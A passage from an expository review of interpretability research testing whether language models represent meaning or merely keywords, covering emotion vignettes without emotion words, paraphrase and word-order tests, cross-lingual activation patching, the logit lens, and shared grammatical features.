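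Probes trained on the remaining examples, using activations from Llama-3.3-70B, transferred well to six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or trained for the task. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes could have learned patterns specific to its labelling. They may also still depend partly on words. On one medical dataset, probes that used only the highest-scoring token or short stretch of tokens performed almost as well as the best ones, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes in that dataset may depend on specific words.

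## Texts that keep the meaning and remove the keywords

A word-count baseline measures how much can be predicted from the words alone in an existing dataset. Researchers can also write new texts that vary the words and the meaning independently. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote four variations on the sentence "The lawyer saved the author". Each keeps or replaces the main words and keeps or reverses who saved whom.

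| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same main words | The author was saved by the lawyer | The author saved the lawyer |
| Different main words | The attorney rescued the writer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

If a model's activations reflect only the words, the original sentence should resemble both sentences in the top row more than those in the bottom row. If they reflect the meaning, it should resemble the left column more than the right. In both cases, similarity should be high when words and meaning are the same, and low when both differ. The predictions differ for "The attorney rescued the writer", an example of the rewording test, and "The author saved the lawyer", an example of the minimal-change test.

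For most texts in ordinary datasets, the concept and keyword accounts make the same predictions. People tend to use words like "devastated" when they write about grief but not when they write about a routine day. A probe trained to separate these two kinds of text could succeed whether the model represents grief or only matches keywords, and more texts of the same kind would not show which. XSTest is an exception because its safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. Translations are an extreme case of texts that express the same meaning in different words.

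### Emotion without emotion words

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) applies the rewording test to emotion. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 vignettes, short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a man's photograph beside a small urn. Most readers will recognise the emotion as grief.

The vignettes cover eight emotions: grief, rage, terror, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Each emotion has four vignettes in each of three topic domains. Grief, for instance, follows a death, the end of a career or the end of a relationship. Keeman paired the vignettes with 96 neutral texts on the same topics. Another 80 texts, from the crowdsourced collection crowd-enVENT, name their emotions explicitly.

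Keeman put each text in a prompt that gave two worked examples and then asked for the text's emotion. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations at the colon after "Answer", just before the model names the emotion. One kind of probe separated emotional from neutral texts, and another chose among the eight emotions.

| Model | Emotional or neutral, no keywords (AUC) | Layer at which this levelled off | Which of eight, with keywords (AUC) | Which of eight, no keywords (AUC) |
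|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 6 of 16 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.000 | 4 of 16 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.000 | 4 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.000 | 3 of 32 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 5 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.999–1.000 | 4 of 42 | 1.000 | 0.987 |

The probes separated emotional from neutral vignettes almost perfectly in all six models, within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Choosing among the eight emotions was harder without keywords, and the AUC fell by 4.6% to 6.6% in the two smallest models and by 1.1% to 1.9% in the larger ones. The worked examples in the prompt contained emotion words, but they did not cause the high scores. Without them, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 1.000 on the first task and 0.938 on the second.

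These results rule out the simplest keyword account, in which the probes detect only words such as "furious". Keeman also argues that models have two separate mechanisms, one that detects whether a text is emotional without needing keywords and one that identifies the emotion and partly depends on them. But deciding whether a text is emotional is easier than choosing among eight emotions, so one mechanism could produce both sets of scores. The two collections also differ in authorship and style, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the missing keywords.

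Probes trained on the texts with keywords reached an AUC of 0.81 to 0.94 on the vignettes, and probes trained on the vignettes reached 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts with keywords. Some of the same directions therefore carry information about emotion in both collections. However, in four of the six models the activations clustered more by collection than by emotion.

Keeman then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. The patch copied the activation at the colon from a run on one text into a run on another, and Keeman counted it as a success if the model's answer shifted towards the first text's emotion. At the best layers, patches succeeded in 75% to 87.5% of cases when both texts had keywords and 45% to 62.5% when both were vignettes. Chance was 12.5%. Patches from texts with keywords into vignettes succeeded in up to 87.5% of cases when both texts had the same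 emotion and in 100% when the emotions differed, though these figures come from only 8 and 17 pairs.

Keeman takes the 100% figure to mean that the patch carries a general signal that the text is emotional, which helps the model classify the vignette correctly. This interpretation does not fit the stated definition of success. If an activation from a rage text always moves the answer for a grief vignette towards rage, it carries the specific emotion. The activation could also contain little more than the answer itself, because the model is about to write the answer when it reaches the colon. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best layer for these patches was layer 26 of 32.

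In another test, Keeman removed the output of one layer's attention heads or MLP at a time. Removing the attention output of layer 9 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lowered accuracy by 52.5% on texts with keywords and by 91.7% on the vignettes. Twelve of the model's 16 attention layers were critical for the vignettes, meaning that removing any one of them lowered accuracy by more than 20%, but only one was critical for the texts with keywords. The Gemma models had at most two critical layers of any kind. Perhaps the small Llama model has to combine more information when no single word reveals the answer. But damaging a model tends to lower its performance most on tasks that were already hard for it, so we would expect some difference anyway.

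### How AIPsy-Affect matches its texts

Four vignettes per emotion and topic were too few for some of Keeman's analyses. Keeman ran 48 tests of whether vignettes about the same emotion were closer together across topics, and none was significant after correction for multiple testing. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) therefore extends the collection to 480 texts, including 192 vignettes, each with its own neutral counterpart. The vignettes cover the same eight emotions in six domains, such as financial betrayal, medical failure and inheritance. More domains make it easier to distinguish a pattern for rage from a pattern for betrayal over money.

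Keeman's vignettes may not contain a word for the target emotion, a close synonym, a related form such as "fury", or a phrase such as "lost his temper". Keeman checked the texts against lists of emotion words and rewrote any that failed. VADER, a sentiment tool that scores texts mainly from a list of positive and negative words, served as a further check.

To make the neutral counterpart, Keeman kept the characters, objects, setting and approximate length, and removed whatever made the situation emotional. In one vignette about rage, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund through six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the fund has grown, the brother co-signed the account and the six transactions are automatic deposits. The two texts have 82 and 81 words.

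The remaining 96 texts have no such counterparts. Half are milder vignettes, used to test whether a model's response grows with the intensity of the emotion. The other half are vivid descriptions of things like a lathe cutting brass, used to test whether a probe responds to rich detail instead of emotion.

### The words that remain

A vignette about grief can avoid "grief" and still contain "funeral". The matching in AIPsy-Affect doesn't prevent this, because describing a betrayal requires some different words from describing a routine transaction. In the example above, only the emotional version mentions a withdrawal, and only the neutral one mentions a spreadsheet. The two also differ in style, since the emotional version has eight sentences, several very short, while the neutral one has six.

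Keeman's own checks show that such words carry information. VADER gave the vignettes significantly more negative scores than their neutral counterparts. None of the strongly positive or negative words it found was the name of an emotion, but they included "death", "died" and "wrong". Keeman reports a Mann–Whitney statistic, which we can convert to an AUC by dividing it by the number of possible pairs:

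$$\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} = \frac{11{,}500.5}{192 \times 192} \approx 0.31, \qquad \text{AUC} \approx 1 - 0.31 = 0.69$$

So a word list not fitted to these texts ranks a vignette as more negative than a neutral text about 69% of the time. By the same calculation, a neural network trained to recognise emotions in Reddit comments reached an AUC of 0.73, only slightly better. The network identified the specific emotion in 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% of texts that contained keywords. Naming the emotions in these vignettes is therefore much harder than detecting that they are negative.

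Both of Keeman's studies used matched neutral texts and looked up words in fixed lists. Neither reports a word-count classifier trained on the vignettes, the baseline that would address the funeral problem. A fixed list can only detect the words on it, while a trained classifier could learn that "urn" or "signature" tends to occur in emotional texts. AIPsy-Affect guarantees that a probe can't separate the vignettes from their counterparts by the names of emotions, but a probe might still separate them by other single words.

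For the first study, Keeman also wrote 24 vivid neutral texts on subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and markets. The probe from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct classified none of them as emotional and gave them an average probability of 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes, so it was not simply detecting vivid writing. But the neutral texts leave out danger, personal relationships and anything at stake for a person, so a detector for words about family, illness or crime would probably have passed this test too.

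A stricter control would keep the suggestive objects but remove the loss, for example by describing an antiques dealer who photographs an urn beside a table set for two. If the probe still gave this scene a low score, single words could not easily explain the result.

Detection was already perfect by layer 3 or 4, which should make us more suspicious that it relied on individual words. The model has had several rounds of attention by then, so it could have combined some words into phrases. But *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that the activations for paraphrases are dissimilar in early layers and become similar only in the central ones. A probe that succeeds in early layers may therefore not need the meaning of the whole scene.

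The vivid neutral texts fit this explanation. At layer 0, where Keeman describes the probe as effectively a bag-of-words classifier, it gave these texts an average probability of 0.32 of being emotional. That average fell below 0.17 by layer 7 and reached 0.04 at layer 10. Yet the probe for the same model already separated the two main sets perfectly at layer 4. The later layers must have added something that removed false alarms, and the main comparison was too easy to show it.

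### Phrases and sentences with the words held constant

The converse test keeps the words and changes how they combine. Two datasets from 2019, HANS and PAWS, made this approach well known. HANS tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that did well on standard tests often relied on shared words and failed on HANS, where that shortcut doesn't work. A model with this weakness might accept that "The judge thanked the lawyer" implies "The lawyer thanked the judge". PAWS contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words, but only some of the pairs are paraphrases.

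Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, tested two-word phrases in BERT and four other models of that period. Across 3,345 pairs of phrases that people had rated for similarity, the models' activations matched the ratings well. They then kept only the 410 pairs whose phrases contain the same words in opposite order. People rate "law school" and "school law" as fairly different (0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1) but "adult female" and "female adult" as similar (0.81). A sum of word vectors would be identical for both phrases in each pair, so it could not predict which pairs people rate as more similar.

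On the reversed pairs, the correlation with human ratings often fell to about zero. It stayed below 0.3 even when Yu and Ettinger placed the phrases in full sentences. They also trained classifiers to recognise paraphrases, using pairs that shared exactly half their words. For example, "communication infrastructure" appeared with both "telecommunications infrastructure", which is a paraphrase, and "data infrastructure", which is not. Accuracy fell from very high to at most about 60%, compared with 50% for chance.

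Newer models may not differ from BERT on this point. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) found that current embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for comparison, are more compositional than BERT. One main finding is that a linear formula predicts a compound word's vector well from the vectors of its parts. A model that only added up word vectors would also do well on that measure.

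Denning and colleagues compared 94 sets of their lawyer sentences in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. In all four models, the activations for "The lawyer saved the author" were closer to those for "The author saved the lawyer" than to those for "The attorney rescued the writer". All three sentences are in the active voice, so grammar can't explain this. People who rated the same kinds of pairs judged the reworded sentence closer. In the models, the reversed sentence was also closer than the passive sentence with the original meaning, which suggests that sentence structure has a strong influence too.

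Overall similarity could miss who did what, however, if a few directions encode it while hundreds of others reflect the words. Denning and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers to tell whether two sentences about a gift had the same giver and recipient. The sentences used 12 constructions, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and a passive version with the milk as its subject. Accuracy was mostly below 60%.

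That low accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one direction has the value +1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman does. The classifier received the difference between the two sentences' activations, which is 0 if the givers match and either +2 or −2 if they don't, depending on which sentence comes first. No single threshold separates 0 from both +2 and −2, so a linear classifier could fail even if the model encoded the giver perfectly. A classifier that used the attention weights of one head reached 79%, so BERT's attention patterns did contain information about whether the givers matched.

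### More recent tests of sentence meaning

Rizwan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two recent embedding models on sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shared many words with the original but differed in meaning. A model passed if it placed the original and its paraphrase closer to each other than either was to the distractor. The models failed throughout their layers, and the chat and base models separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably only in the later ones. The embedding models were almost perfect when the distractor named a different entity, but did poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed.

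This difference may explain an apparently conflicting result. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrases of a question were closer to the original than distractors were, even though the distractors shared more of its words. The distractors were other entries from the same collection, chosen for similar wording, and may have differed in subject, which is easier to detect than a change in who did what.

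The most detailed recent study of this kind is *Computation Over Geometry* (2026), by Deng, an independent researcher. Deng took sentence pairs from a multilingual version of PAWS and balanced them so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had equal word overlap. A classifier given only this overlap had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than chance. Deng then compared two procedures. In one, the model processed each sentence separately, and a probe or a similarity score compared the resulting vectors. In the other, the model processed both sentences in one text, and a probe used the activations at the last token.

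| Model | Similarity of separate vectors | Probe on separate vectors | Probe on both sentences together | Same, with second sentence swapped for another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.521 | 0.566 | 0.756 | 0.457 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.530 | 0.514 | 0.897 | 0.542 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.553 | 0.563 | 0.915 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.556 | 0.572 | 0.941 | 0.520 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.569 | 0.557 | 0.938 | 0.473 |

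The models therefore compute whether two sentences agree when they process them together, far better than a count of shared words could. Deng concludes that sameness of meaning is not a property of the separate vectors, but one of the tests behind this conclusion is uninformative. It applied a linear probe to the two vectors placed end to end. Such a probe scores each sentence separately and adds the scores, so its result can't depend on whether the sentences match, however well the vectors encode their meanings.

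Other tests support the more modest conclusion that the separate activations contain some of the relevant information, but in a form that is hard to extract. The probe in the table could compare the two vectors through their products and differences, but it still did little better than chance. A small neural network that could compare the sentences token by token reached between 0.68 and 0.87, but only after training on 49,000 pairs, compared with about 1,200 for the probe on the joint text.

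Replacing the second sentence with an unrelated one brought the joint probe back to chance, so the probe depended on the pairing. This doesn't rule out a shortcut based on word order, because Deng matched the number of shared words but not their arrangement. Such a shortcut is less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because the probe also worked on other data. Without further training, it scored 0.72 to 0.75 on pairs of questions from a different dataset and 0.75 to 0.82 on Chinese sentences. Deng also built a set of question pairs in which each first question appeared once with a duplicate and once with a non-duplicate that shared as many words. New joint probes scored 0.80 to 0.83 on this set, while word overlap alone scored 0.52.

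In Llama-3-8B, the joint signal was strongest at layer 16 of 32. Keeman's probe had already reached its perfect score at layer 4 of the same model. The tasks and prompts differ, but we would expect this if comparing two rearranged sentences takes more combining of words than noticing an emotional scene does.

The models did not always use the information in their activations when they answered. When Deng asked them directly whether two sentences had the same meaning, Qwen2.5 base models with 3 to 32 billion parameters scored an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. Llama 3 and Mistral scored only about 0.61, although probes on their activations reached about 0.90.

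## The same meaning in different languages

Translation replaces nearly every word of a text but keeps most of its meaning. "Flower" and the Chinese "花" share no characters, and texts in unrelated scripts share almost no tokens apart from digits and punctuation. If a model forms the same internal pattern for both words, string matching cannot explain it.

Related languages make the test easier to pass. English and French share an alphabet and many words, such as "animal", so a pattern common to both could still depend on spelling. Script can matter even within one language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) describes a finding that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script activates a largely different set of language-related features.

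*One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) recounts a 2019 finding that a multilingual version of BERT could apply what it had learned in one language to another, even when the two had no vocabulary in common.

### How training could link the words

A model could connect "flower" with "花" through statistics alone. Its training data may include dictionaries and web pages that give the same text in two languages. Even without these, both words tend to occur near words for gardens, petals and gifts. The shared pattern might then be an entry in a learned bilingual dictionary, a synonym list extended to other languages.

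This loophole doesn't undermine the claim that the pattern is independent of particular strings, since everything a language model represents comes from the statistics of its training data, but it limits what the pattern shows about combined meanings. A bilingual dictionary could link "dog", "bit" and "man" to their translations without representing who bit whom. Agreement across languages on whole sentences is stronger evidence of combined meanings, especially when the sentences contain the same words in different roles. Deng's probe for matching sentences provides some of this evidence, since it still worked on Chinese pairs.

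Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested whether models need to train on two languages together to represent the same meaning in similar ways. They compared small models, each trained on separate texts in one of nine languages. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the non-English training data. They gave two models at a time the same sentences, each in its own language, and computed a score that is high when sentences close together in one model are also close together in the other. In the last layer, the score averaged 0.78 for translations and 0.17 when they shuffled the pairs. It was higher for English and German (0.82) than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64).

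They then fitted a rotation that maps the English model's activations onto the German model's. When they patched a rotated English activation into the German model as it completed a factual sentence, the German model usually gave the English model's answer.

Two languages can therefore produce similarly arranged activations without parallel training texts. But Zhou and colleagues fitted the rotation on parallel sentences, so the researchers supplied the link between the languages. Unlike shuffled pairs, translations also resemble each other in length, names and numbers. The similarity was about as high in early layers as in late ones, so it may come largely from individual words.

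### Patching concepts between translation prompts

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether a model handles a concept separately from the language expressing it. Their main model was Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each prompt gave five examples of translated words, then a new word to translate, and ended with the quotation mark that opens the answer.

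In their first experiment, the source prompt asked for a German word, such as the one for "book", to be translated into Italian. The target prompt asked for a French word, such as the one for "lemon", to be translated into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the source prompt into the same layer of the target run, one layer at a time, and recorded which answer became most likely. They averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts.

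| Layer patched | Most likely answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon (target) | Chinese (target) |
| 12–16 | limone | lemon (target) | Italian (source) |
| 17–31 | libro | book (source) | Italian (source) |

The middle row is the most informative. By layer 12, the last position contains the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept, so the patch carries only the instruction into the target run. Attention heads in later layers still bring the concept from the French word for "lemon", which the patch has left alone, so the model answers "limone". From about layer 16, the last position also contains the concept, and the patch replaces both.

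This order fits two hypotheses. The model may represent the concept independently of language and use one procedure per output language to express it. Or it may store a French version of "lemon" and use a separate procedure to turn French words into Chinese ones.

To distinguish them, Dumas and colleagues patched the position of the word to be translated instead of the last token. They replaced the stream there from a chosen layer onwards with an average over five source prompts, all about the same concept but with different input and output languages. If each activation is the sum of a concept vector $z_C$ and a language vector $z_{\ell_i}$, averaging $k$ of them leaves the concept intact:

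$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Patches that started anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15 made the model very likely to give the source concept in Chinese, and the average worked better than a single source prompt. Averaging five prompts with the same language pair brought no such improvement. If the concept had a separate representation in each language, the average across languages would be a mixture that the model had never learned to translate.

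This result is weaker because Chinese was among the five input languages, so one source prompt contained the word that the model was supposed to produce. The comparison with a single language pair doesn't address this problem, because those prompts were German to Italian, but a further experiment does. Dumas and colleagues patched averaged activations into a prompt that asked for a definition, and the model wrote definitions about as good as those it gave when asked directly. When the definitions were in English or French, none of the source words was in the same language as the answer.

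The averaging test is therefore strong evidence that the representations for different languages are related. It is weaker evidence that they are identical, because an average of five similar but not identical vectors could also work.

Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B also translated better from averaged activations. The stage at which the model answers "limone" was less pronounced in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, which suggests that they determine the language and the concept in overlapping layers. The order also depends on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when multilingual models recalled facts.

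Later work supports the view that models represent language separately from content. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026), swapping a small set of directions in a late layer switched the output language in about 66% of cases, while swapping all the other directions never did. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the attention heads most important for translation also help the model write grammatically in a single language, so translation seems to reuse general-purpose components.

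Other interventions have been less successful. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found that adding directions for bilingual concepts had limited effects, which varied with the language pair and with how the words split into tokens. The concepts Dumas and colleagues tested were simple, mostly things one can draw. They did not study words with no ready equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

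### Reading the middle layers with the logit lens

The debate about whether models "think in English" began with a technique called the logit lens. After its last layer, a transformer multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The stream has the same number of entries after every layer, so researchers can apply the same step early:

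$$P^{(j)} = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(U h^{(j)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(j)}$ is the rescaled residual stream after layer $j$. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English. In one prompt, the model had to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. In the 70B model, the lens gave almost uniform probabilities over all tokens in the first 40 of 80 layers. From layer 41 to 70, it gave English words such as "flower" higher probabilities than the Chinese ones, and this reversed only in the last ten layers.

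Wendler and colleagues were cautious about concluding that the model translates into English and then into Chinese, because the lens detects only the part of the stream that affects the token scores. On their measure, the stream's alignment with the output tokens was only about 20% of a typical token's until around layer 70, and then rose to 30%. The middle layers therefore hold much that the lens cannot detect.

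A simplified example shows how a language-neutral state could look English. Suppose the stream has one entry for the concept of a flower and one for the output language, where positive values mean Chinese. Let the row of $U$ for "flower" be $(1,\ -0.5)$ and the row for "花" be $(0.6,\ 0.5)$. The English word has the larger first entry because it appeared more often in the training data.

| Stream (concept, language) | Score of "flower" | Score of "花" | Logit lens reads |
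|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (4, 0) | 4.0 | 2.4 | English |
| Late layer: (4, 3) | 2.5 | 3.9 | Chinese |

In one explanation, the middle state contains no information about language and the model never translates anything into English, even though the lens decodes that state as English. Wendler and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind, in which the model works with concepts that are biased toward English.

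### A neutral space or an English one

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argued that the bias toward English is stronger. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, then checked whether the logit lens decoded the English equivalent of each word at some layer. It often did for nouns and verbs. In Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B, function words such as "du" and "le" mostly appeared without their English equivalents appearing first.

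The share of words with an English stage varied by model. For Mandarin, it was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model trained on the most languages.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models with topic vectors computed from sentences in each language and counted how often a model then wrote a coherent sentence containing the intended word. Vectors computed from English worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. They argue that vectors from all languages should have worked about equally well if the space were universal. But English vectors might also work better because the models were trained on far more English text and so learned English concepts more precisely.

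Another of their results supports a shared space. They mixed a model's activations for "The capital of Canada is" with those for its Dutch translation, and the model still named the right city about as often as before.

This dispute affects how we should interpret the translation tests. If a model translated every foreign word into English, a shared pattern for "fleur" and "花" could just be a detector for the English word "flower". The pattern would not depend on the input's spelling, but it would still detect an English keyword. A concept that lies closer to English output words would not have this problem.

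Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, showed that the answer also depends on the method of measurement. They compared the logit lens with a second method, which models each language's typical activations at each layer as a cloud of points and calculates which cloud a new activation probably belongs to. On the same activations, the logit lens detected more English, while the second method tended to assign them to the language of the task. The gap was largest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1.

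The second method is also inconclusive because it has to assign every activation to one of the candidate languages. A neutral state could appear only as uncertainty between them. Using this method, Bayazit and colleagues found the languages mixed in earlier layers than they did with the logit lens, but they conclude that neither method directly reveals a single internal language.

Training data affects how strongly a model favors English. In translation tasks that involved no English, Llama 2 gave English words the most probability, Aya 23 gave them less, and the more multilingual Apertus gave them the least. In *OpenSeal* (2026), the logit lens generally showed more probability on English words in a model trained only on parallel texts than in one trained on multilingual text, especially in layers 30 and 31. Training also affects whether a model shares concepts between languages at all.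 *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured how much models' internal concepts overlapped between English and Mandarin sentences. In GPT-2, whose training data was mostly English, translated pairs overlapped hardly more than shuffled pairs. The difference was larger in Llama and Qwen models.

The evidence fits a shared space with an English bias better than it fits literal translation into English. The activations that Dumas and colleagues averaged worked without any English input, and Zhou and colleagues found similar arrangements in models trained on almost no English. Neither result rules out that some models often pass through English words before reaching an answer.

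### Opposites in three languages

Most of these experiments concern single words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a task that combines two meanings. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced how it reached each answer.

The researchers built a replacement model, which imitates the original's MLPs using 30 million features, each active on few texts. They traced which features influenced one another and the answer, then tested the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model. The explanation has three parts: the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to ("small") and the output language.

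| Features replaced | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Synonym, taken from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Small size | Heat, taken from an English prompt | An opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The same answer in the other language |

The first intervention is good evidence that the languages share a representation of the operation itself, because features for synonyms, found in an English prompt, also changed the operation in French and Chinese. A bilingual dictionary linking "small" to "petit" would not explain this effect. The intervention required unusually strong activation. Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their ordinary level, and the answer changed at about four times the ordinary level in all three languages.

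Of the 27 features in the parts of the explanation labeled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified explanation of every prompt, so the three computations were similar but not identical. The features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on the English words than on their translations, as we would expect if English were the default output.

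To measure sharing more broadly, Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs on many topics and divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. Features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and either English or French. The baseline was unrelated paragraphs, which differ in topic as well as in what they say, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the features represent what a paragraph says about its topic.

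*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) used the same kind of replacement model on language models trained with different mixtures of languages. It reports nearly identical representations across languages, followed by language-specific processing in later layers.

Replacement models reproduce the original model imperfectly, and they reuse its attention patterns without explaining them. In the antonym task, the features for "opposite" act partly by changing what attention heads attend to, so the method misses a crucial step in getting from "small" to "large". Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successful cases.

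### Shared grammar

Grammatical categories are a different test from nouns because languages mark them in different ways. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that track number, gender, tense and similar categories in 23 languages. They trained sparse autoencoders and probes on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B.

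For each language and category, the researchers selected the 32 features that most affected the probe's output. Up to half of these were shared across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the Llama probes' performance fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the quarter of those features that were influential in the most languages reduced it to 64%, so a small group of features accounted for most of the drop.

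The removals show only what the probes relied on. A feature for plurals could still just detect word endings from many languages, so Brinkmann and colleagues changed single features while Llama translated sentences into English, French, German or Turkish. This often changed singular to plural or present tense to past, usually without affecting other grammatical categories. The same feature can therefore influence the grammar of the output in several languages, which detecting endings in the input would not explain. Some changes failed, though, and the method typically required activations far above their normal range.

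Negation was an exception to the general pattern of sharing. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that Brinkmann and colleagues found only weak overlap between languages for negative polarity, the category that covers words such as "not". But they compared individual features, so they could have missed a common direction spread over many features.

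## How meaning is combined from early to late layers

The features that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares between languages lie mostly in its middle layers. This fits a common account of transformers, in which early layers handle words and grammar, middle layers handle meaning, and late layers combine information from the whole text.

Much of the evidence for this account comes from BERT. Tenney and colleagues trained probes on BERT's layers in 2019, and Dalvi and colleagues clustered its activations in 2022. Both groups found information about words and grammar in earlier layers than information about meaning (Almeida, Zhu and Ning, 2026, *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*). But Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, points out that newer models may behave differently and that most studies followed only one kind of information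 through the layers.

Researchers can follow the process more directly by measuring, at each layer, how much the activation at one word depends on the other words.

### Joining word pieces into words and names

A model often has to assemble words before it can combine their meanings, because the tokenizer splits many words into pieces. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, studied about 77,000 names of places and historical figures. The tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open models, divides 97% of them into more than one token, with a median of three. The starting vector at the last token of such a name represents only a fragment of it, so attention has to bring in the rest from the earlier tokens.

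Barenholtz compared the models with static word embeddings to find out what the models add to the words. Static embeddings give each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to occur near it, and a name is represented by the average of its words' vectors. Linear predictions of a place's coordinates from these averages explained 50% to 59% of the variation, compared with 88% to 91% in earlier research that used activations from Llama 2.

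Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish two places that share a name, so Barenholtz also tried static vectors for Wikipedia articles, each of which belongs to one particular place or person. These vectors predicted coordinates as well as Pythia-2.8B did and year of death as well as Llama-2-7B did. On these tasks, much of the models' advantage over averaged word vectors seems to come from identifying which entity a string of tokens refers to.

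Bogdan's results suggest how early this happens. He gave Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, short phrases such as "An apple" and trained classifiers to detect 20 features, such as being edible, that people had listed for 300 objects. The classifiers were most accurate in layers 2 to 7, not at the starting vectors. Bogdan suggests that the model may first have to join pieces such as "app" and "le". But the starting vectors might also be organised more by grammar than by meaning. Comparing objects with one-token names to objects with longer names would help to separate these explanations.

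Joining tokens into a word is still close to keyword matching, because a model could recognise "apple" from a stored list of token sequences. It is harder to explain what the model does with a word after recognising it.

### What context adds to a word

The word "walk" can be a noun or a verb. A model could represent its use as a verb by adding a vector for "walk" to a vector for verbs in general, or it could have something specific to "walk" as a verb. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how much of each there is. They averaged the activations for a word $i$ over its uses in a grammatical class $c$ and split the average into four parts:

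$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all words and classes. The word effect $\alpha(i)$ is the word's average minus $\mu$, and the class effect $\beta(c)$ is the class's average minus $\mu$. The interaction $\gamma(i,c)$ is what remains after subtracting these three terms.

Suppose that one entry of the activations has these averages:

| | Noun | Verb | Average for the word |
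|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| run | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average for the class | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The overall average is 4, and the effects of "walk" and of verbs are each 6 − 4 = 2. These add up to 8 for "walk" as a verb. The actual value is 9, so the interaction is 1. For "run" as a verb, the sum is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4 and the actual value is 3, so the interaction is −1.

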